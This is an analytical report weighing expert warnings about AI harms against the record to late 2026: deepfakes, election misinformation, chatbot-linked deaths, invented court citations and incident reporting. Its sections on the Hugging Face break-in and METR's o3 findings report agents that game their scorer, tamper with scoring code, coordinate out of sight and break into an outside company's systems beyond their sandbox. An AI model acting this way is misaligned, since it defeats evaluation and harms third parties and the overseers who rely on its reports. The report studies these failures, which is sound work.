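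The 2018 report's clearest miss was the harm to people whose faces are put into pornographic videos using AI. Users of the website Reddit began making such videos in late 2017, and Brundage and colleagues mentioned them as an early sign that people might stop trusting video evidence, which they considered a political problem. None of their 19 scenarios covered harm to the people in the videos, although the journalist Samantha Cole had reported in *Motherboard* in January 2018 that users were making them of friends and classmates. In 2019 the Dutch firm Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found 96 per cent were pornographic.

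The problem became much larger once a popular chatbot could do the editing. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them involving children. The group sampled 20,000 of 4.6 million posts and judged 65 per cent sexualized and 0.5 per cent likely to show children. Because 0.5 per cent of the sample is only about 100 posts, chance alone could have made the estimate of 23,000 too high or too low by about a fifth. The group did not check whether people had consented to the edits, so some of the 3 million images may have been harmless.

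xAI, which makes Grok, limited the image tools to paying users and banned edits that put real people into revealing clothes. The European Commission opened a formal investigation, and authorities in Britain, France and California opened their own, The Record reports. The British regulator can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*.

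The longest series of figures on AI-made abuse images comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up 14 per cent from 2024. Videos alone rose from 13 to 3,440, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026). If both figures are right, the total for 2024 was about 7,040, nearly all still images, and the number of stills fell by about a third in 2025. Someone who tracked only stills would have thought that year that the problem was shrinking. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports 6,310 stills in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

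Those figures also depend on how much material the charity's analysts find and assess, so reports from victims are a useful check. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) says that a British service where children can report sexual images of themselves had received 420 reports of images the children thought someone had faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

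### Elections

Many people, by contrast, expected deepfakes to do the most damage in politics. In January 2024, at the start of a year of elections around the world, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years. Later that month, a political consultant arranged calls to New Hampshire Democrats in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Biden still won, and nobody has shown that a deepfake decided a national election that year.

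In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed cases that *Wired* magazine had collected. Half had no deceptive intent. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used an AI copy of his own voice to talk to voters. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content would have been cheap to make without AI. They concluded that the supply of fakes matters less than the demand for them. Their sample contains only cases that reporters found, so it could miss fakes shared in private messages.

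AI may turn out to influence voters in another way, through persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade.

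These results suggest that the warnings about 2024 focused on the wrong method, since the most effective one was an open argument rather than a hidden fake. But both studies were experiments. A real campaign would have to get voters to start the conversation, and those who did might already agree with the campaign.

In the American elections of November 2026, the best-measured problem with AI was ordinary error. NPR (November 2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports a test of seven chatbots for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 per cent of their answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface,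 but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Nobody knows how many people missed a vote because of a wrong answer.

### Biological weapons

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the 26 people who wrote the 2018 report, gave one of the few warnings with a date. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years, without safeguards, AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. By the end of that period, in July 2026, no such attack was publicly known.

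The lack of an attack so far is weak evidence against the warning. Even if the risk had risen to 5 per cent a year, the chance of three years without an attack would be about 86 per cent (0.95³ ≈ 0.857). Amodei's forecast also depended on a lack of safeguards, and developers have added some. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. As with the millennium bug, the lack of harm could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was small.

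### Deaths, court filings and medicine

The most serious alleged harms involve chatbots that people talk to about their lives. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service on which users chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle this suit and several others. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy that October, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026).

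OpenAI faces similar claims. One suit alleges that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide (Bloomberg, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). Florida was the first state to sue the company, according to its attorney general's office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By November 2026 at least eight states had sued, alleging that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. These are allegations, and a settlement does not establish what caused a death.

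Companionship is a small share of chatbot use, but there are so many users that a small share can still involve many people in danger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT responded well to 99.9 per cent of them, it would still fail 1,200 people a week. Some of the 1.2 million would have been in danger without a chatbot, and some conversations may prevent a death, but neither number is known.

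The reports of 2018 and 2021 did not describe this harm, but a 1976 book by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described something similar. In 1966 he had written ELIZA, a simple program that could imitate a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed to see people confide in it. He wrote in the book that brief exposure to the program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

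Lawyers' mistakes with AI are much better documented than doctors'. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of rulings about such inventions, which had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. These errors become known because opposing lawyers look up the cases and judges describe the mistakes in public rulings. The number of recorded cases may therefore reflect how carefully court filings are checked as much as how often AI makes mistakes.

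Medicine often has no one to check for errors the way an opposing lawyer does. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that OpenAI's transcription software invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1 per cent of the recordings tested. The Associated Press reported that year that hospitals were using a note-taking tool built on the software, and that the tool deleted the original recordings. A doctor who remembered the appointment could still notice an invented sentence, but nobody could check the notes against the recording later.

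### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, without being told to, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR, an outside evaluation group, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

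METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains why scoring mattered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible by mistake. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already found the right code through a shortcut. They had read that the scorer would also check how they got it, so they kept looking for a way to fool the scorer. But OpenAI's version had no such check, and the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

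Some agents identified the problem in their written reasoning. One wrote that an action was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but might lead to the solution.

The agents obtained some private data and a large number of passwords and keys. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the breach to its own tests, KQED reports. By then someone had alerted the FBI, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams saw agents leaving messages in late May, and in early July the agents' activity crashed an internal server. Engineers rebuilt the server and the tests resumed, because the leaders handling the crash did not realize the agents were communicating. Users of the Therac-20 radiation machine had made a similar mistake when they treated its blown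 fuses as a nuisance.

The outside investigation had limits. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", did much of the reading. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that some of its decisions about the text were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

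Legal consequences came quickly. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena. California sued on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI misled the public about safety and is a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and the Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes him as saying it was one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

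### Foreseen, but where?

Researchers had long described this kind of failure. OpenAI itself points to an experiment from about ten years earlier, in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. Arnold and Toner explained the same behaviour in 2021 as "reward hacking", the usual term for meeting an objective as written while missing its purpose. Scott and Yampolskiy cite papers from 2002 and 2012 arguing that confining a very intelligent AI would be difficult or impossible.

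Almost all the accidents in Arnold and Toner's scenarios happen to the organizations or customers that use AI, such as utilities, hospitals and armies. Arnold and Toner hoped that testing would catch most reward hacking before anyone relied on the system. But in July 2026 the test itself harmed another AI company. A regulator using their scenarios to decide where to send inspectors would have started with power stations and chemical plants.

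The papers on confinement are the best reply to this objection. A confined AI is nearly always in its developer's hands, so the papers in effect named the right place. They also predicted the right kind of failure, but they overestimated how capable the AI would have to be. They assumed an AI far more intelligent than any person, and the July agents needed much less intelligence than that.

The rule for uncaught errors also predicts an early failure at the developer. OpenAI's exposure was high because it launched tens of thousands of agents in this evaluation, more than most customers would run at once. It gave some of them impossible tasks, which raised the error rate by making cheating more likely, and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The rule assumes that errors are independent, but here one agent set up the message board and hundreds of others then used what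 they found there.

Developers' laboratories may also look worse than other workplaces because they keep better records. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning and could trace the attack to its own test. If an agent at an ordinary company did the same thing, investigators might mistake it for a human hacker. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the attack the first publicly known case of its kind, but earlier cases may have gone unrecognized or undisclosed.

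### What incident counts leave out

Several organizations keep lists of AI incidents, and people often use them to show where harm is growing. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, relies heavily on press reports. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, used it to count 149 incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024, a rise of 56 per cent.

The incident count does not account for how many people use AI. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and 300 million a year later. If its growth is a fair guide to the use of AI in general, incidents per million users fell from about 1.5 to 0.8, even though the total rose. The comparison is crude because the database covers every kind of AI, including face recognition and driverless cars. But without some measure of use, a rising total cannot show whether AI is becoming more dangerous or only more common.

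Press attention also shapes the lists. Nearly all the examples in Scott and Yampolskiy's 2019 catalogue come from the previous three years, when journalists and companies had begun to use the term "AI" far more freely. Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the term's meaning shifts and that their judgments of blame are partly subjective. Their list includes a flaw in Intel's processors, a currency exchange that lost $137 million when the only person with the master password died, and Chinese censorship software that worked as its makers intended. A count of the entries by sector would therefore include several things that few people would now call AI failures.

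The totals also depend on what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face attack could count as one event or as the actions of 700 agents. It also led to two technical reports, a letter from 15 states, a subpoena and a lawsuit, all of which made news, so a database that counted articles would record it many times. A database that counted events would record it once, and would also record the 3 million images from Grok as one event.

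Blame is hard to assign in other cases. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company did not report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. A database might list the case as misuse by the shooter, as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards or as both. Readers could not tell from any of these labels whether the shooting would have happened without AI.

### Which warnings named the right sector

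The table compares nine of the main warnings with the record up to December 2026. "Wrong time" means the harm occurred in the expected sector but later than forecast.

| Warning | Record so far | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored scams and impersonation (Brundage and colleagues, 2018) | $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 | Borne out |
| State surveillance (Brundage and colleagues, 2018) | Widespread face recognition in China by 2019 | Borne out |
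| AI-assisted hacking (Brundage and colleagues, 2018) | First large public cases in 2025 | Wrong time |
| Terrorist attacks with autonomous robots or drone swarms (Brundage and colleagues, 2018) | No major attack known | Undecided |
| Disasters in power grids, chemical plants and missile defence (Arnold and Toner, 2021) | No comparable accident known | Wrong sector so far |
| Deepfakes deciding elections (many experts, 2024) | Far more harm from sexual images and fraud | Wrong sector |
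| Large-scale biological attack (Amodei, 2023) | None known | Undecided |
| AI that cheats on its task or escapes confinement (several authors, 2002–2021) | The Hugging Face break-in | Borne out |
| Delusions from talking to chatbots (Weizenbaum, 1976) | Lawsuits over paranoia and deaths, mostly undecided | Probably borne out |

Five of the nine warnings named the right sector, two named the wrong one, and two cannot yet be judged. That record is better than the famous stories about failed forecasts suggest, but some of the correct warnings were easy to make. China was already building its surveillance system in 2018, and fraud was already the largest internet crime. Brundage and colleagues also described so many kinds of attack that some were likely to happen. Treating the five-year horizon as a strict deadline would make the warning about terrorists a miss.

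The warnings look less accurate when the comparison starts from the harms. This section has described eight: fraud, hacking, sexual deepfakes, wrong voting information, deaths linked to chatbots, invented court cases, medical errors and the agents' break-in. The warnings in the table, together with Arnold and Toner's skin-cancer app, named the sector for five of them. They missed the invented court cases, the wrong voting information and the sexual deepfakes. The first two needed chatbots that answer almost any question fluently, which did not exist in 2018. Sexual deepfakes already existed in 2018 and, judging by the figures for Grok, have harmed far more people than the agents' break-in did.

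## Ways to anticipate where the next AI failures will appear

Expert warnings have missed several of AI's early harms. Someone deciding where to send AI inspectors next year could rely on experts again, study how people use AI, look for weak safeguards, or collect reports of small accidents and near misses. All of these methods draw on experience with older technologies, so their value depends partly on whether AI is developing in a similar way.

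### Whether AI follows the earlier pattern

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms start using the products, and organizations and laws adjust. Each stage can only move so fast, so a sudden improvement in the models does not bring an equally sudden change in the economy. They expect AI's large effects to take decades, as electricity's did in factories.

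"Against Predictive Optimization" listed about 50 uses of software that helps make decisions about people by predicting what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Mistakes in these decisions can do serious harm, and most of the software still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are hard to test. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

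*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the speed of adoption and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious. Hospitals still lack a good sepsis tool, but one study found 76 per cent of doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. That figure looks high beside the American Medical Association's survey, in which more doctors used AI for notes and billing than for diagnosis. The group's main argument does not depend on doctors, because it concerns AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory can use its own models for research without waiting for anyone else to reorganize.

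In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI progress. METR, an outside evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and had guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The group took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times (roughly 2 to the power 0.8). They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

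The forecast relies heavily on one evaluator's estimate for one company. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent, so the model was wrong about something important. The dates also change a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

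The group has forecast the pace of the technology well, however. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. Most other forecasters underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too slow. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly.

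Forecasters can predict a technology well and still be wrong about its effects. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, wrote an essay describing what 2026 would look like. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that those about society were mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. Wise found that American forecasts from 1890 to 1940 were also more accurate about technology than about its effects. Someone could therefore accept the AI Futures Project's dates for AI progress and still doubt that anybody knows which sector will suffer first.

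The two sides disagree most about whether AI must spread before it can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that an AI that takes orders too literally would fail early tests and never reach an important job. The Hugging Face break-in does not fit this view well, because the harm happened during a test at the developer. They have also narrowed their claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), where they say that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational change. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to expect accidents in hospitals to come gradually, but it offers little protection against misuse or against failures inside a laboratory.

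Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests of whether AI has left the historical pattern. One is whether AI systems are improving themselves without human oversight. METR's estimate suggests movement in that direction, although people still direct the work. Another is whether labour markets, schools and law can adapt within years, and here the old pattern seems to hold. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, found no link up to early 2026 between how much of an American industry's work language models could do and its job gains or losses. They point out that either slow adoption or AI having no effect on jobs would produce this result.

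### How fast AI has spread

People have adopted generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, nearly 40 per cent of American adults used it two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The internet took about five years to reach a similar share after it opened to commercial traffic in April 1995, and personal computers took about 12 years after the IBM PC's release in August 1981. By August 2026, Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* put the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 using generative AI at 60.8 per cent.

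The start dates affect the comparison, but not enough to change the order. OpenAI began selling access to a language model in 2020, and counting from then would give AI about four years. Narayanan and Kapoor make the better objection that a personal computer was expensive while a chatbot can be free, and that trying something once is not the same as relying on it.

Data on working hours partly support them. In August 2026, 40.5 per cent of American workers used generative AI for work, but they spent only 5.3 per cent of all working hours using it. If users work the same hours as everyone else, that is about 13 per cent of their time, or five hours in a 40-hour week. The time they reported saving comes to about two hours. Use is still growing. The estimate for August 2024 was between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of hours.

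Other surveys have produced similar results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90 per cent of generative AI users use it every week but only a quarter use it every day, and that survey results conflict on whether use at work is still rising. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption at work "widespread but shallow" because workers in many occupations use AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do.

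Figures for companies vary even more. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September. The Census Bureau's survey had found that about 18 per cent of firms were using AI at the turn of the year. Most of the gap probably comes from the sample, since the higher figure seems to cover customers of Ramp, a business-spending company, rather than all American firms.

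Individuals have adopted AI in a few years, while organizations are still working out what to do with it. This gap matters for safety because safeguards are often among the complementary changes that organizations must make to use a new technology well, and they can arrive as late as the others. Lawyers could start drafting with ChatGPT the week it came out, but courts and law firms took much longer to agree on rules for checking citations, and in the meantime some lawyers cited court cases that it had invented.

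### Four ways of looking ahead

Following expert warnings means asking people who understand a technology what could go wrong, then preparing for what they describe. Unlike records of use or accidents, warnings can cover harms that have never happened. But a long list will often be right by luck. A list of 8 out of 20 equally likely sectors will include the sector of the next harm 40 per cent of the time. In New York in the 1880s, inspectors following expert warnings would have gone to the right place, where anyone could see the wires. In the 1990s, they would have gone to power stations, while criminals were starting to use email.

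Analysts can anticipate some failures from data on where people already rely on AI. They count uses by task and setting, then estimate how many errors will get through, using the exposure formula that explained the early computer accidents. This works well for frequent, mild harms. It would have pointed to the delays that were common in news reports about software, and probably to wrong answers about voting, since people constantly ask chatbots for information.

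The method would have been useless for the Therac-25, because there were only eleven machines. It would also have ranked personal conversations with chatbots low, because requests for writing on ChatGPT in 2025 outnumbered messages about relationships or personal reflection by about twelve to one. An analyst would have ranked the personal messages above writing requests only if each was at least twelve times as dangerous, which the usage figures don't show.

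The records themselves have problems. Bick and colleagues found that measures based on chat logs tend to put conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. A log might show a million requests to edit text without showing how many of the texts were medical notes. Analysts also sort use by existing occupations and sectors, but some of the activity that matters may not exist yet. Esposito and Zhang calculate that firms started in 1978 or later employed 42 per cent of American payroll workers by 1998. Computers did not create all of those firms, but anyone who studied only the employers of 1978 would have missed them.

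One way to anticipate failures is to look for weak safeguards, starting from the checks on each use rather than from the technology. An inspector asks who would notice a wrong result, how soon, and what would stop it from doing damage. The inspector also asks whether anyone has recently removed a check or is relying on one designed for an older system. An inspector using this method would have picked out the Therac-25, the British Post Office's accounting software and OpenAI's test of its agents.

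Weak safeguards are common, and most never lead to a disaster. American power companies looked vulnerable throughout the 24 years between the first warnings and the first Ukrainian blackout. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended against AI-assisted hacking. They are probably right, but that list covers too many places to inspect. The method also requires access to companies, and those with poor checks have little reason to let inspectors in.

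Reports of near misses and other incidents can give early warning of serious accidents when small events are more common than large ones. Suppose an AI system causes one serious accident in every 100,000 uses and 50 near misses for each accident. After 10,000 uses, the chance of an accident is only about 10 per cent, but the chance of at least one near miss is more than 99 per cent. Aviation uses this principle, and American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of near misses to a NASA system since 1976.

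People dismissed the warning signs of both the radiation overdoses (blown fuses) and the Hugging Face break-in (a crashed server). Early press reports would also have shown the harm of sexual deepfakes, which the 2018 forecast missed. The method cannot help with the first event of its kind unless someone recognizes a smaller version. It also depends on who reports, since, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, lists drawn from the news reflect the press's biases.

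The methods go wrong for different reasons, so an area that several of them point to deserves more attention. In late 2026, all four point to AI agents inside the developers' own laboratories. The AI Futures Project has warned about them, the laboratories use them heavily, METR and OpenAI have documented gaps in how OpenAI ran its tests, and agents have already broken into another company. Legal work by agents is a less obvious candidate. Its use is growing very fast and lawyers cannot quickly test the output, but the recorded harm is mostly embarrassing court filings.

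### What exists in late 2026

Governments have begun to require incident reports. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, which gained the power to fine them a year later. A code of practice that several leading developers have signed gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Separate rules in the Act cover AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit.

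Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

These laws cover disasters better than near misses. California's definition includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, would probably count only if it met the second description. The public cannot yet judge how well the law works, because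 the state's first anonymized summary is not due until 2027.

AI labs' threat and usage reports have produced more so far, including the first large cases of AI-assisted hacking, but the companies choose what to publish. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2025 of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how criminals and other attackers use AI, and they want governments to fund research on this.

Outside evaluators have found at least one important precursor to a later failure. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had tried to cheat in about 30 per cent of its runs on one set of research tasks, including by tampering with the code that scored it. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to fool a scorer. METR had identified the kind of failure and the setting, but had not foreseen that hundreds of agents would cooperate or attack an outside company. Evaluators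 mostly study the models and their makers, so their work is less useful for predicting what will go wrong in a clinic.

Forecasting platforms combine many people's predictions and record how accurate they were. Metaculus, one of the best known, has asked whether an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage by 2032. The question has a clear answer, but it covers every sector, so the forecast cannot help an inspector choose between a hospital and a power station. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a general problem, because forecasters need questions that can be settled without argument and are therefore pushed towards narrow milestones. For example, Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions. Its users gave a 95 per cent chance of reaching it by 2040, but that forecast is little help to employers judging whether AI can replace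 their staff.

Forecasts of rare disasters are especially hard to score. If one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and another at 3 per cent, the probability of ten years without one is about 90 per cent if the first is right and 74 per cent if the second is. Ten such years would favour the lower estimate by only about 1.2 to 1, giving the platform almost no evidence about who was right.

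### First harms and worst harms

The same arithmetic supports a serious objection to relying on the record of past harms at all, because a technology's first harms need not be its worst. Suppose one use of AI kills 500 people every year, and another has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing a million. The second kills 10,000 people a year on average, twenty times as many. But after ten years, the record would show 5,000 deaths from the first and, nine times out of ten, none from the second. A government that matched its safety budget to that record would make a terrible mistake by neglecting the more dangerous use.

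The example depends on the 1 per cent figure, and if the true figure were below 0.05 per cent, the government would be right to put the common harm first. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for such numbers, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model, and that experts' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI pursues the wrong goals with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero. The AI Futures Project rejects setting such risks aside, because not knowing a probability is a poor reason to treat it as small. That part of its case seems right to anyone who accepts that a catastrophe is possible.

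Small harms are useful evidence about large ones when they have the same cause. The Hugging Face break-in is a small version of the accident that the AI Futures Project fears, in which developers lose control of their agents, so studying it should help prevent a larger one. Online fraud and biological attacks have different causes, so even a perfect record of fraud would leave the risk of a biological attack as uncertain as before. Makrehchi recommends handling the two kinds of risk separately, with ordinary standards and audits for everyday uses and measures such as limits tied to dangerous capabilities, staged release and international coordination for extreme ones.

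In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described why it is hard to act before there is any record of harm. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. New York faced this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, when companies went to court to keep their overhead wires.

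When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Chatbots with many uses did not fit these categories, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before they passed the Act. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that early rules can lock in categories like these.

Fast adoption makes the dilemma harder. A government that needed five years to study a technology and pass a law would have finished well before personal computers reached 40 per cent of Americans. With generative AI, the same government would still be working on the law when more than 60 per cent of Americans were using the technology.

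Collingridge proposed keeping decisions easy to correct, so that a mistake does less harm when it comes to light. Narayanan and Kapoor call a similar approach resilience, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm. They list measures that would help whatever AI turns out to do and whichever sector it affects, including early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for researchers. After automated trading apparently contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall, whatever its cause.

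This is a good answer for harms that people can survive and study, which include nearly everything that has gone wrong with AI so far. It is weaker for the catastrophes in the objection. Some of the measures that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend against biological attacks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, are specific to biology, and governments would adopt them only if they already considered biology a likely place for a disaster. A general reporting system would also come too late if the first incident were irreversible.

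Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project therefore call for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown in developing the most advanced AI, followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, though many others remain sceptical. Narayanan and Kapoor object that restrictions on who may build or release AI concentrate power and create a single point of failure. They would rather spread defences across society.

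Kapoor and Narayanan say that people on both sides nonetheless support transparency requirements, audits and protection for safety researchers. As of their 2026 essay, the US federal government had taken no concrete action on any of these.
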